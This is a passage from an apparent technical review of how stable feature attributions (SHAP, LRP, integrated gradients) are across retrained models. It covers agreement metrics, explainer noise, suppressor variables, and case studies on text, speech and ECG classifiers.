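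Architectures may also differ in which positions they draw on. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had three language models continue texts of up to about 8,000 tokens and used LRP to find which earlier tokens contributed to each new one. Mamba with 130 million weights and LLaMA 3 with 8 billion both relied most on the last few tokens, though LLaMA 3 made more use of the middle distance. LLaMA 2 spread its relevance more evenly over the text. However, its output was nonsense beyond 4,000 tokens, the length it was trained on, and much of the relevance sat on line breaks and start markers, so the more even spread may not reflect better use of context. The transformers and Mamba also needed different LRP rules, so some of the contrast may come from the attribution method. The models differ so much in size and training that the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining difference is due to architecture.

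## Measuring stability, and why agreement is not correctness

Kendall's $\tau$, which Neely and colleagues used to compare attribution methods on one model, works just as well for comparing one method's scores before and after retraining. Researchers also use several other measures, but two attributions can be nearly identical by one measure and completely different by another.

### Measures of agreement

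Take two attributions $\phi$ and $\phi'$ of the same input, which has $d$ elements. The simplest comparison is the Euclidean distance:

$$D(\phi,\phi')=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$$

It depends on the size of the scores and only indirectly on their order. Rank correlation depends on the order alone. If $n_+$ pairs of elements come in the same order in both attributions and $n_-$ pairs come in opposite orders, Kendall's coefficient is

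$$\tau=\frac{n_+-n_-}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Spearman's coefficient, the ordinary correlation computed on the ranks, serves the same purpose.

People who read attributions mostly look at the top of the list, and the top-$k$ Jaccard distance covers only that part. Let $T_k$ and $T'_k$ be the sets of the $k$ elements with the largest absolute scores. Then

$$D_{\text{Jac}}=1-\frac{|T_k\cap T'_k|}{|T_k\cup T'_k|}$$

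For $k=3$ the possible values are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, for zero to three replaced elements. Order within the top three makes no difference. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) does take order into account and gives most weight to the top. If $A_\ell$ is the share of the first $\ell$ places that two rankings have in common, Hwang and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^{d}A_d,\qquad p=1-\tfrac1d$$

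and report $1-\text{RBO}$, which is 0 for identical rankings.

Suppose a model gives three events the scores (0.30, 0.28, 0.05). The table compares these scores with three that a retrained model might give.

| Scores after retraining | Euclidean distance | $\tau$ | Top-1 Jaccard distance | $1-\text{RBO}$ | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.28, 0.30, 0.05) | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
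| (0.30, 0.05, 0.28) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| (0.60, 0.56, 0.10) | 0.41 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the leading event has changed, but the distance is only about 0.03 and the Pearson correlation is 0.99. Those two numbers alone would make the attribution look stable. In the last row, all scores have doubled, so the distance is about fifteen times as large although the ranking is the same. Kendall's $\tau$ is equal in the first two rows, but $1-\text{RBO}$ is three times as large when the change is at the top.

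Rankings by absolute score also do not show changes of sign. An event whose score goes from 0.30 to −0.30 keeps its rank, although it now counts as lowering the risk instead of raising it.

The exact Jaccard distance counts near-duplicate features as different. If a record contains a diagnosis and the drug that doctors prescribe only for it, replacing one with the other counts as much as replacing it with an unrelated feature. One remedy is to group correlated features and accept any member of a group as a match. This can change which method appears most stable. *MCIR* (2026) proposes a feature-scoring method that is the most stable on 20% and 40% subsamples under the grouped measure, but not under the exact one.

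With many retrained models, a single summary figure is convenient. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, recommend a correlation measure for comparing many settings and box plots for studying individual models, and add that there is no perfect solution. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, use the measure under the name mean correlation with the mean explanation (MCWME). For $m$ models it is

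$$\text{MCWME}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{corr}\Bigl(\phi^{(i)},\;\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\phi^{(j)}\Bigr)$$

Each model's attribution is thus compared with the average of all the others.

MCWME tends to look high because averaging removes much of what is peculiar to single models. If every pair of attributions has a correlation of 0.5 and all have the same spread, MCWME is 0.50 for two models, 0.63 for five and 0.70 for a hundred. Values from studies with different numbers of models are therefore not directly comparable. MCWME can also be high when the explanations are not meaningful. Loncour and colleagues got about 0.7 from retrained language models on sentences whose class depended on the absence of a name, so no word in the sentence gave the class away. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence tended to score highest, which suggests that part of the agreement came from word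 position.

The attribution method also affects measured stability. The 2026 position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* gives the example of three image networks that all classify chest X-rays almost perfectly. InceptionV3 had the most stable heat maps under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 had the most stable under Grad-CAM++. A claim that larger or more regularised models have more stable attributions therefore needs to specify the method.

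### Varying one seed at a time

Changing only the training seed measures how much attributions vary between trained models, and changing only the explainer's seed measures how much they vary between runs of the explainer on the same model. LRP uses no random draws, so the second experiment is unnecessary for it.

The two results don't simply add up to the total variation, because the sources interact. Take the SHAP score of a linear model, $w(x-E[x])$, with $x=5$, a weight $w$ of 1 in one model and 2 in another, and a background average of 3 or 4:

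| | Background average 3 | Background average 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $w=1$ | 2 | 1 |
| $w=2$ | 4 | 2 |

Changing the background moves the score by 1 in the first model and by 2 in the second. An experimenter who tests the background on only one model would miss this difference. Running every combination of training seed and explainer seed avoids the problem but takes far more computing time.

### Repeated SHAP runs on tabular data

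Hwang and colleagues applied the protocol to four tabular datasets, using decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, small neural networks and a tabular transformer. They ran Kernel SHAP with 100 background rows and five seeds for each source of variation. Five runs make ten pairs, so each person in the test set contributed ten comparisons per source.

A distance means little without something to compare it with, so the team worked out how far apart random attributions would be. For the Euclidean distance, they took two attributions that each divide a total of $T=0.4$ at random among $d$ features, with an average share $\rho$ going to the $r$ leading ones. The expected squared distance is

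$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X-Y\rVert^2=\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\Bigl(1-\frac{\rho^2}{r}-\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{d-r}\Bigr)$$

where a larger $\kappa$ keeps each draw closer to the average division. With ten features, $r=3$, $\rho=0.7$ and $\kappa=10$, the square root is about 0.15. The team varied $\rho$ and $\kappa$ and took the lowest result as the threshold, which comes to about 0.12 for ten features. The distance of 0.03 that hid a change of leading event in the example above is far below that.

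For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and multiplies the probability of any other ranking by $q$ for each pair of features it reverses. They set $q$ to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The difference between two random draws around the same centre then shows how much disagreement to expect.

These reference values are rough. The team chose the central values of $\rho$, $\kappa$ and $q$ to match the variation in its own results, and says that exceeding a threshold is not a test of statistical significance. For the top three features, the threshold was below 0.5, so a single replaced feature was enough to exceed it. The percentages for the top three are therefore the share of comparisons in which the two runs had different sets of features there.

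The table gives explainer noise for the transformer with randomly drawn background rows.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Different top three | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

Almost none of these comparisons exceeded the threshold when measured by Euclidean distance. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious payment trouble, even the top-ranked feature changed in more than 40% of comparisons. The team thinks many features in this dataset have similar scores, so small fluctuations reorder them. For several model types on this dataset, rankings varied at least as much for confident predictions as for uncertain ones.

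The German Credit applicant whose top three features changed completely between two runs is an extreme case. No feature made this applicant's top three in more than three of the five runs, and existing credit lines ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. For the median applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Model variation generally exceeded explainer noise only on the two small datasets. The researchers consider this consistent with learned models differing more when training data are scarce. But they tuned the models by grid search, and the training seed also controlled model selection, so some of the model variation may come from networks that differed in width, depth or learning rate.

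On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 cut disagreement about the transformer's top three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, disagreement fell to practically zero with all 313 training rows. On German Credit, the neural models still had 9–13% disagreement with all 790 training rows, because 16 features have 65,536 subsets and Kernel SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of them. Even with only 100 background rows, however, one run on the 9,000 test borrowers of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

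None of the four tables closely resembles a long medical history. A fifth dataset, with 420 heart patients and 278 features, is closer in length. Its top three features differed in 78–84% of comparisons, although the team had limited SHAP to ten features per explanation. Results from tables with eight or ten columns may therefore understate the noise in attributions for long sequences.

Hwang and colleagues state several limits. The explainer seed did not control Kernel SHAP's choice of subsets, so the experiment can't fully separate the two sources. This matters most for German Credit, because Kernel SHAP had a large enough budget to evaluate every subset on the other three datasets. They did not run a full grid of seeds, and the ten pairs are not independent because they share five runs. The four datasets differ in many ways, so they can't show that size determines which source dominates.

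Stable attributions can be misleading. In one of their experiments, they summarised the training data by cluster centres (K-means) instead of drawing background rows at random. Repeated runs agreed closely, but with this background SHAP estimates a different quantity than it does with the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the top-three feature sets differed from the set obtained with the full training data as background, compared with 6% for random rows.

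### A stable score for an irrelevant input

Attributions can also be perfectly stable and still give a false picture of the data. Suppose the target is $s$ and a model receives two inputs, $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, where $s$ and $d$ vary independently. A linear model outputs

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=w_1s+(w_1+w_2)d$$

Suppose a linear model predicts $s$ from two inputs, $s+d$ and $d$, where $d$ is unrelated to $s$. Whatever its seed, the model fits exactly only if its weights are $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$. For $s=2$ and $d=3$, with averages of zero, SHAP gives the first input a score of 5 and the second a score of −3. A hundred retrained models that fit exactly would all produce these scores, with a Euclidean distance of 0 and an MCWME of 1. Yet the second input receives a nonzero score even though knowing $d$ alone does not help predict $s$.

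Inputs like $x_2$ are called suppressor variables. They help the model by letting it subtract noise from another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. A marker indicates a disease perfectly, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees that sex has a large score may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor. The score is still faithful, because the model does use sex.

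A version of SHAP that takes correlations into account reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. This version fills in a missing input with what the known one implies, instead of drawing it independently. If $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed with equal variance, the best guess of $s$ from $x_1=5$ is 2.5, and the best guess from $x_2=3$ is 0. The Shapley formula then gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2.5-0)+\tfrac12(2-0)=2.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(2-2.5)=-0.25$$

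The irrelevant input still gets a score, though a much smaller one.

Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea, using synthetic images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor with no information about the class was in the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. They trained classifiers on 100 such datasets and checked whether attribution methods ranked the signal pixels above the rest.

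At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. But SHAP (in the version that accounts for correlations), LRP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around each input) still gave the upper right corner substantial average scores across many images. LRP gave it a higher average score than the lower left corner, which had signal and no distractor. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LIME levelled off at about 0.6, while SHAP and LRP did moderately well.

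The covariance between each pixel and the model's output came close to a perfect score. In the two-input example, this method gives

$$\text{Cov}(x_1,f)=\text{Var}(s),\qquad \text{Cov}(x_2,f)=0$$

so the suppressor gets nothing. However, the benchmark is limited to linear models and normally distributed data, and covariance fails when inputs matter only in combination. If a complication occurs when exactly one of two drugs is present, and each patient has an even and independent chance of receiving either, neither drug correlates with the outcome, although together they determine it. Two extensions of the covariance approach to single images also produced maps that hardly reflected the particular image, which makes them a doubtful choice for explaining one patient's risk.

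Wilming and colleagues point out that robustness checks cannot show that an explanation is correct. That requires data with known relevant features, and even then correctness depends on whether "relevant" means relevant to the outcome or to the model. Their benchmark uses the first meaning, so a method that reports exactly what the model uses would lose points wherever the model uses features unrelated to the outcome.

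### The same scores for different models

Agreement between attributions doesn't show that two models work the same way, either. Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, trained LSTMs and small transformers on sequences of eight symbols, with five seeds for each of three tasks. The answer was yes in the first task if the sequence began with two identical symbols, in the second if any two neighbouring symbols were identical, and in the third if any symbol occurred twice. All models reached at least 98% test accuracy.

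Lu and Datta then explained the LSTMs' predictions on 1,000 sequences like 11234567, for which the correct answer is yes in all three tasks. Ordinary Shapley values were the same for all three LSTMs, with the credit split equally between the two 1s and none given to the other symbols. Yet moving the second 1 to the end would change the correct answer to no in the first two tasks but not in the third.

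Their remedy, order-sensitive Shapley values, gives each symbol a second feature for its position, so a sequence of $n$ symbols has $2n$ features. When a position feature is absent, the method shuffles that symbol with the others whose positions are absent. For the sequence abcd with only the positions of a and b present, it averages the output over abcd and abdc. The usual Shapley formula then divides the credit among all $2n$ features.

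This method gave credit to the first two positions in the models for the first and second tasks, but not in the model for the third. A variant that preserves relative order and lets the group of symbols shift along the sequence also distinguished the first two tasks. For the second task, it again singled out the two 1s, which count wherever they are adjacent. For the first task, it spread the positional credit over the whole sequence, because moving almost any symbol pushes the pair away from the start.

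The difference also matters for real language models. The transformer BERT, fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence follows from another, tends to predict that "The lawyers visited the doctors" follows from "The doctors visited the lawyers". It scored 58% on a test set of such pairs. Lu and Datta compared two versions trained to correct this error. One was trained on additional examples with inverted sentences and scored 67%. The other was retrained on examples that a model without access to word order could not learn, and scored 72%.

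For the pair with swapped nouns, ordinary Shapley values were identical for the two repaired models. The order-sensitive values showed that the first model had become less likely to output yes when the words overlapped, but no more sensitive to word order. Lu and Datta confirmed this by testing the models on pairs of identical sentences, where yes is always correct. The original BERT scored 100%, the second repaired model 94% and the first 64%.

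*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) makes a more general objection to importance scores for time series, which assign a single number to each variable and time step. That number doesn't show whether an early value affects the forecast directly or only through a later value, or which other variables it acts together with. The preprint argues that a faithful explanation should recover these dependencies, and that an input should get no credit if the forecast doesn't depend on it once all the other inputs are known.

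One of its examples bears directly on retraining. Suppose the second value of a series is always a fixed multiple of the first, $x_2=\delta x_1$, and compare two models:

$$f_1=\beta x_2,\qquad f_3=\beta x_2+\gamma(x_2-\delta x_1)$$

The expression in brackets is zero for every real series, so the models make the same forecast for each one. In the preprint's experiment, both Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients gave $x_1$ a score of 0 in $f_1$ and 0.20 in $f_3$. The preprint counts the 0.20 as an error because the models' forecasts never differ on real series. But the functions differ, and their forecasts would too if a faulty sensor broke the link between the two values. Someone who wants to know how $f_3$ would behave in that situation needs the 0.20 score.

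The preprint's formal argument against SHAP is also too broad. According to the argument, every version of SHAP gives a nonzero score to $x_1$ in a model like $f_1$ when the two values are correlated. That is true when SHAP fills in missing values based on the known ones. When SHAP draws them independently from background data, $x_1$ gets a score of zero because its weight is zero, as in the preprint's own experiment.

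It proposes instead a table of influences with an entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and time lag. No existing method fills in such a table reliably. Two methods designed for time series, FIT and WinIT, avoided the false credit in $f_3$ but also gave $x_1$ a score of zero in a third model that used it directly.

### Different scores that are both faithful

Suppose a hospital prescribes a drug to every patient with a particular diagnosis and to nobody else, so the two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in its records. One trained model may output $x_1$, and a retrained copy may output $x_2$. They make the same prediction for every real patient, but the SHAP scores are proportional to (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. The top-1 Jaccard distance between the two attributions is 1, the largest possible value.

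Neither attribution is wrong, because deleting the diagnosis from the record changes only the first model's output and deleting the drug changes only the second's. An explainer that gave both models the same scores would be more stable but less faithful. Hwang and colleagues also note that attributions may differ between retrained models because the models really do behave differently.

Averaging the two attributions gives (0.5, 0.5). These scores describe a model that outputs the average of the two predictions, but neither of the original models. This is because, with the same background data, the Shapley values of an averaged model are the averages of the separate models' Shapley values. If a hospital uses only the first model, the averaged scores would overstate the drug's contribution to that model's prediction.

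Explainer noise should be interpreted differently from variation between models because it occurs when explaining a single model. If the intended background is the full training data, differences between attributions computed with random samples of 100 rows are estimation error, which can be reduced by using more rows or averaging more runs. Extra explainer runs do not remove differences between two models.

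Large differences between retrained models can also be an artefact of the attribution method, as they were with the LRP-half rule on the LSTM adding task. That problem could be detected only because the task was known. Constructed data, such as synthetic medical events with known causes, allow a similar check of how well the attributions overlap with the true causes. With real records, analysts can change the disputed inputs to each model and compare the effects. In the hospital example, this means entering the diagnosis without the drug. No patient in the data has that combination, so the two models' accuracy on real patients cannot be used to predict the result.

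## Why equally accurate models give different attributions

The example of the hospital whose patients always receive a drug and a diagnosis together shows that two models can make the same predictions and still rank their inputs differently. To see how training produces such a pair, we can work through a linear model with two weights by hand.

### Two tokens that always occur together

Suppose that half of the training sequences contain both token A and token B, with a target of 2, and the other half contain neither, with a target of 0. The model outputs $w_Ax_A+w_Bx_B$, where $x$ is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent. Because $x_A=x_B$ in every sequence, half the mean squared error depends only on the sum of the weights:

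$$L=\tfrac14\,(w_A+w_B-2)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_A}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_B}=\tfrac12\,(w_A+w_B-2)$$

Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, therefore moves both weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes while their sum converges to 2.

| | Starting weights (A, B) | Final weights (A, B) | Output when both are present | Top token |
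|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | (0.6, −0.2) | (1.4, 0.6) | 2 | A |
| Seed 2 | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0.6, 1.4) | 2 | B |

When both tokens are present, gradient times input and LRP return the final weights as scores. SHAP with the training data as background returns half of each weight, so the ranking is the same. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, either token is equally likely to rank first, and two seeds disagree about the top token half the time.

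Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ also multiplies both weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After $t$ steps, the difference $d$ between the weights is

$$d_t=(1-\eta\lambda)^t\,d_0$$

With $\lambda=0.01$ and 10,000 steps, the two seeds end here:

| Learning rate | Share of the difference left | Final weights, seed 1 | Final weights, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
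| 0.01 | 37% | (1.14, 0.84) | (0.84, 1.14) |
| 0.001 | 90% | (1.35, 0.63) | (0.63, 1.35) |

The weights now add up to 1.98, because the decay also reduces their sum. The top token still differs between the seeds, since decay shrinks the difference between the weights but never changes its sign. At the higher learning rate, the Euclidean distance between the two attributions falls from 1.13 to 0.42, while the top-1 Jaccard distance stays at 1. An experimenter would therefore conclude that weight decay helped only if they reported the Euclidean distance.

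The error also shrinks much faster than decay reduces the difference. At a learning rate of 0.01, the error falls by about 1% per step, so the fit is practically perfect after 1,000 steps. About 90% of the difference remains at that point, and early stopping would end the run long before decay had reduced it much.

### What the example leaves out

Real inputs rarely coincide perfectly. Suppose that 2% of the sequences contain only one of the two tokens, A and B equally often, with a target of 1. These sequences push each weight towards 1, and the difference between the weights shrinks exactly as fast as under a weight decay of 0.01. The weights (1, 1) are now the only best fit, but after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 37% of the starting difference remains. If 20% of the sequences contain only one token, almost none remains. A few such sequences are therefore not enough to make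 the two weights equal within an ordinary training run.

The example also uses plain gradient descent. Adam, the basis of AdamW, rescales the gradient separately for each weight. This makes no difference in the example, because both weights receive the same gradients, but it does matter if the inputs have different scales. Suppose B is 2 whenever A is 1, and both weights start at zero. Plain gradient descent then ends with contributions of 0.4 from A and 1.6 from B. Adam moves both weights equally and ends with contributions of 0.67 and 1.33. Both models output 2.

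Non-linear layers are the largest omission. Even a second linear layer that multiplies the sum by a weight $v$ changes the result, because the contributions then differ by $v(w_A-w_B)$ and the gap grows if training enlarges $v$. With non-linear units, which units are active depends on both the starting weights and the input, so a single retrained network may give a larger attribution to A for some patients and to B for others. No short formula covers this case, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

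### Two hundred retrainings of one language model

Most text classifiers now start from a pre-trained network, so retrained copies share nearly all of their starting weights. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, tested whether such copies also give similar attributions. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French transformer with 110 million weights, 200 times on the same 8,000 articles from the Belgian broadcaster RTBF to distinguish news from opinion. Only the seed changed between runs, and the only starting weights it affected were those of the small classification head.

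To decide which models were equivalent, they compared the highest accuracy $a$ and the lowest accuracy $b$ in a set of models, using $n=1{,}000$ test articles:

$$z=\frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}},\qquad \bar p=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

A $z$ value below 1.96 counts as no significant difference in accuracy. All 200 models together give $z=5.0$, but the 100 with the closest accuracies give $z=1.05$. With this test set, accuracy gaps of up to about 1.3 percentage points are not significant, but a larger test set would show significant differences between some of these models.

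The team then computed LRP scores for two news texts of about 50 tokens each and correlated the scores of different models:

| Models | Accuracy (%) | Correlation, text 1 | Correlation, text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1–96.6 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 150 closest | 94.5–95.9 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 100 closest | 95.0–95.7 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 50 closest | 95.3–95.6 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

Choosing models with more similar accuracy did not make their attributions more similar. The text mattered more. Both texts were short news items and the models were the same, but the correlation between the models' attributions was more than twice as high for the second text as for the first.

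Some of the disagreement was large. For one political article, the models with seeds 1 and 2 gave most relevance to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the model with seed 3 gave most to nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". Depending on which model's attributions they saw, a reader might conclude that the classifier relies on style or on subject matter.

Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the proportion of adjectives. Training always reaches the same solution, so the explanations never change, but accuracy was only 88.9%. They then added nine features based on words that several CamemBERT models had ranked highly. Accuracy on articles from a different newspaper rose from 76.8% to 80.6%, and the explanations remained just as stable. The best CamemBERT model reached 90.5% on those articles.

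The correlations are based on two texts and one attribution method. The team suspects that part of the variation comes from giving each word a single score. Such scores can't describe a model that relies on combinations of words, and this mismatch may make them more sensitive to the seed.

A later experiment suggests that the stability of attributions depends on which weights training can change. Bogaert (2025), in *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers*, compared fully fine-tuned CamemBERT models with models whose pre-trained layers were frozen, so that training changed only the roughly half a million weights in the classification head. Both kinds had an average accuracy of 96.0%. The frozen models' LRP scores agreed more on all the texts shown, whether the comparison covered every word or only the highest-ranked ones. This is unsurprising,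 since the frozen models have identical layers below the head. Reducing the numerical precision of the fully fine-tuned models to four bits after training made little difference.

### One telling word, or none

Loncour and colleagues looked for properties of texts and tasks that affect how much attributions differ between models. For each task, they fine-tuned 200 models with different seeds, kept 100 equivalent ones and applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to texts that all 100 classified the same way. They measured agreement with MCWME, which gives higher values than the correlation between individual models. If all 100 models are equally similar, an MCWME of 0.7 corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.5, and an MCWME of 0.4 to less than 0.2.

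Their simplest task used 10,000 English sentences of ten words. Sentences in one class contained the name "John", and those in the other contained "James" instead. All models reached 100% accuracy, agreement was almost perfect, and the name received nearly all the relevance. Unlike in the two-token example, a single word carries the whole signal, so there is nothing to divide between tokens.

When the team shuffled the words in every sentence and trained new models, agreement fell slightly. The drop was significant for all but one of the 80 texts compared, even though word order is irrelevant to the task. They suggest that the transformers pick up small relations between words that should not matter, and that these relations show up in the LRP attributions. Bogaert also describes a test that added a full stop to every sentence in both classes. This lowered agreement too, and the last word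 of the sentence gained relevance, although neither the shuffling nor the full stops made the task harder.

In the next task, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models still classified every example correctly, but MCWME for that class fell to about 0.7 because LRP can assign relevance only to words in the input. Attributions for a low-risk prediction may have the same problem when a patient's record lacks any serious diagnosis, because the reason for the prediction isn't among the listed events.

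Loncour and colleagues also compared two real tasks. Models reached 99.8% accuracy when sorting research abstracts into astrophysics and number theory, and about 96% on the French news and opinion task. Stability differed significantly between the tasks, and by more than it had with word order or the missing name. The researchers attribute the gap to vocabulary, because the two scientific fields have distinctive terms, while telling opinion from news takes more attention to how words relate. This explanation implies that attributions would be more stable for the abstracts. It is plausible, but the French articles were also more than twice as long on average, and the two languages required different pre-trained models.

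### News is steadier than opinion

Stability also differs between the two classes of the French task. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) applied LRP to 100 CamemBERT models on ten excerpts of 69 to 129 tokens. With all words included, MCWME was generally between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion, which indicates moderate agreement on the overall pattern of relevance. When they kept only the highest-scored word from each model, MCWME was much lower for every text, so the models agreed far less on which word was most relevant.

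In the same study, 42 people classified the same excerpts and highlighted the words that decided their classification. People agreed somewhat more on opinion than on news, while the models agreed more on news. People also agreed more than the models did on the most important word. The opinion excerpts evidently contain cues that readers recognise, so a shortage of cues can't fully explain why the models disagree.

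The earlier CamemBERT study offers a possible clue. The words that several of its models ranked highly for news are largely weekdays and reporting verbs such as "specified" and "explained", along with the abbreviation of a news agency. Those for opinion are more mixed and include "unemployed", "in short", "Hitler" and "Latin". The models may recognise news by a small set of recurring markers and opinion partly by their absence, much as in the task with the missing name. Nobody has tested this. Bogaert leaves the cause open and mentions text length as another candidate, since opinion pieces in the training data are about twice as long as news pieces.

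### Cues spread over a whole recording

In speech, the evidence for a class can be spread across the entire input. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (August 2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues fine-tuned the speech transformer wav2vec2 with nine seeds per task. The tasks were to identify the speaker, identify the speaker's gender, and interpret spoken commands, with separate outputs for the action, the object and the location. Accuracy was at least 99% throughout, and the models for each task almost always made the same predictions.

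For each pair of seeds, the team measured what share of the top-scoring 20% of input positions the two models had in common. Random scores would give about 0.2. At fine time resolution, even integrated gradients, the most consistent of the four methods, stayed below 0.5 on most tasks. The main exception was the gender task, where integrated gradients on the network's internal features reached a median of about 0.7, though with a wide spread. LIME was barely above chance in most cases.

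Averaging the fine-grained scores over each word did not help much, and no combination exceeded 0.6 on the command tasks. Removing a whole word from the input and recording the change in output worked much better on those tasks, but it did not make attributions reliable for gender or speaker identity.

The two-token example suggests why removing whole words can help. Removing A alone lowers the output by 1.4 in one model and 0.6 in the other, but removing A and B together lowers it by 2 in both. Like A and B, the sounds in a spoken word occur together. In the linear model, adding the separate scores for A and B would also give 2. This method failed for speech, probably because a few milliseconds of sound have a small, noisy effect on a deep network, and that effect depends on the surrounding sound.

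A model, however, can recognise a voice from almost any part of an utterance, so different models can rely on different parts, even when words are treated as units. Among the commands, agreement was lower for location than for action and object. Shen and colleagues suspect this is because sentences contain more redundant clues to location.

### Heart signals: the method matters more than the diagnosis

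In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained one-dimensional convolutional networks on about 870,000 electrocardiograms from Utrecht, each reduced to a single representative heartbeat. For each of nine diagnostic classes, they used ten networks with different starting weights. The mean area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exceeded 0.95 for every class. They then applied 12 attribution methods and correlated the resulting attribution scores across the ten networks for each class.

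The abstract gives a mean correlation of 0.41 to 0.65 "for most methods", but Guided GradCAM had a mean of only 0.29, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, reached 0.82. The overall mean in the discussion is 0.52, which is lower than the mean for any individual class (0.54 to 0.62), so the team must have calculated the overall and class means in different ways.

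The method had a far larger effect than the diagnosis, with means differing by 0.53 between methods and by 0.08 between diagnostic classes. The texts in the CamemBERT studies differed more than these diagnoses did, perhaps because averaging over many recordings hides the differences between individual patients.

SmoothGrad's high agreement across seeds is hard to interpret. When the team replaced the weights of one trained network with random ones, layer by layer, most methods' attributions lost all resemblance to the originals, but SmoothGrad's did not, even with every layer randomised. Some of its agreement must therefore come from the signal or the network's structure rather than from anything the network learned. Yet SmoothGrad also did best in a test of faithfulness, so its scores evidently do locate points that the models depend on. Distorting the 30% of data points that it ranked highest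 reduced AUROC to about 0.50, compared with 0.92 for GradCAM.

In the study by Arends and colleagues, some of the variation in attributions between seeds may faithfully reflect differences between the networks, because the ten networks for each class are only similarly accurate. The team counts this variation as a failing of the attribution methods, but also suggests that different starting weights lead to different, equally valid internal representations.

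### When the explainer's settings suit only some of the models

A retraining experiment can also overstate how much models vary if the explainer is noisy. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) studied the Rashomon effect, which is the existence of many equally good models for the same data. They trained 20 bidirectional LSTMs on AG News, a dataset of short news texts, and 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets. They varied only the starting weights and kept the models whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

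The surviving models had nearly identical output distributions, but their attributions were often far apart when the team compared the top features (11 words for AG News). Euclidean distances frequently gave a different result. For gradient methods on the tabular data, these distances were small and varied little. Similarly, weight decay can leave two attributions close together even though different tokens rank highest.

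The abstract also reports that "hyperparameter-tuning plays a role". This concerns the explainer's settings, such as the number of samples. It isn't evidence about learning rate, weight decay or model size. The team explained each input ten times with the same model and measured the average distance between the results. For Kernel SHAP, these were:

| Dataset | Input features | 25 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
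|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry Bean | 16 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 83,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 102,000 | 1,800 | 0.16 |
| AG News | about 43 words | 65,000 | 334,000 | 6,400,000 |

The enormous values are numerical failures. The pattern suggests that too few samples leave the coefficients of Kernel SHAP's regression practically undetermined. The team used the Captum library, which had a default of 25 samples. That was too few for all of these datasets except perhaps the smallest, and a sequence with hundreds of events would need far more.

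Equally accurate models also needed different numbers of integrated gradients steps along the path from the baseline to the input. One LSTM needed 25 steps to reach the point where a further increase no longer halved the remaining error, most needed 100, and the last two needed 300, although the networks differed only in their starting weights. If the number of steps is the same for every model, the attributions will be accurate for some models and not for others, and the error will look like a difference between the models.

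Müller and colleagues chose 300 samples for Kernel SHAP, but on AG News two runs with that setting on the same LSTM still gave attributions 0.95 apart on average. The Kernel SHAP distances they report between different LSTMs therefore include a good deal of noise from the explainer, not only differences between the models.

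## Model size

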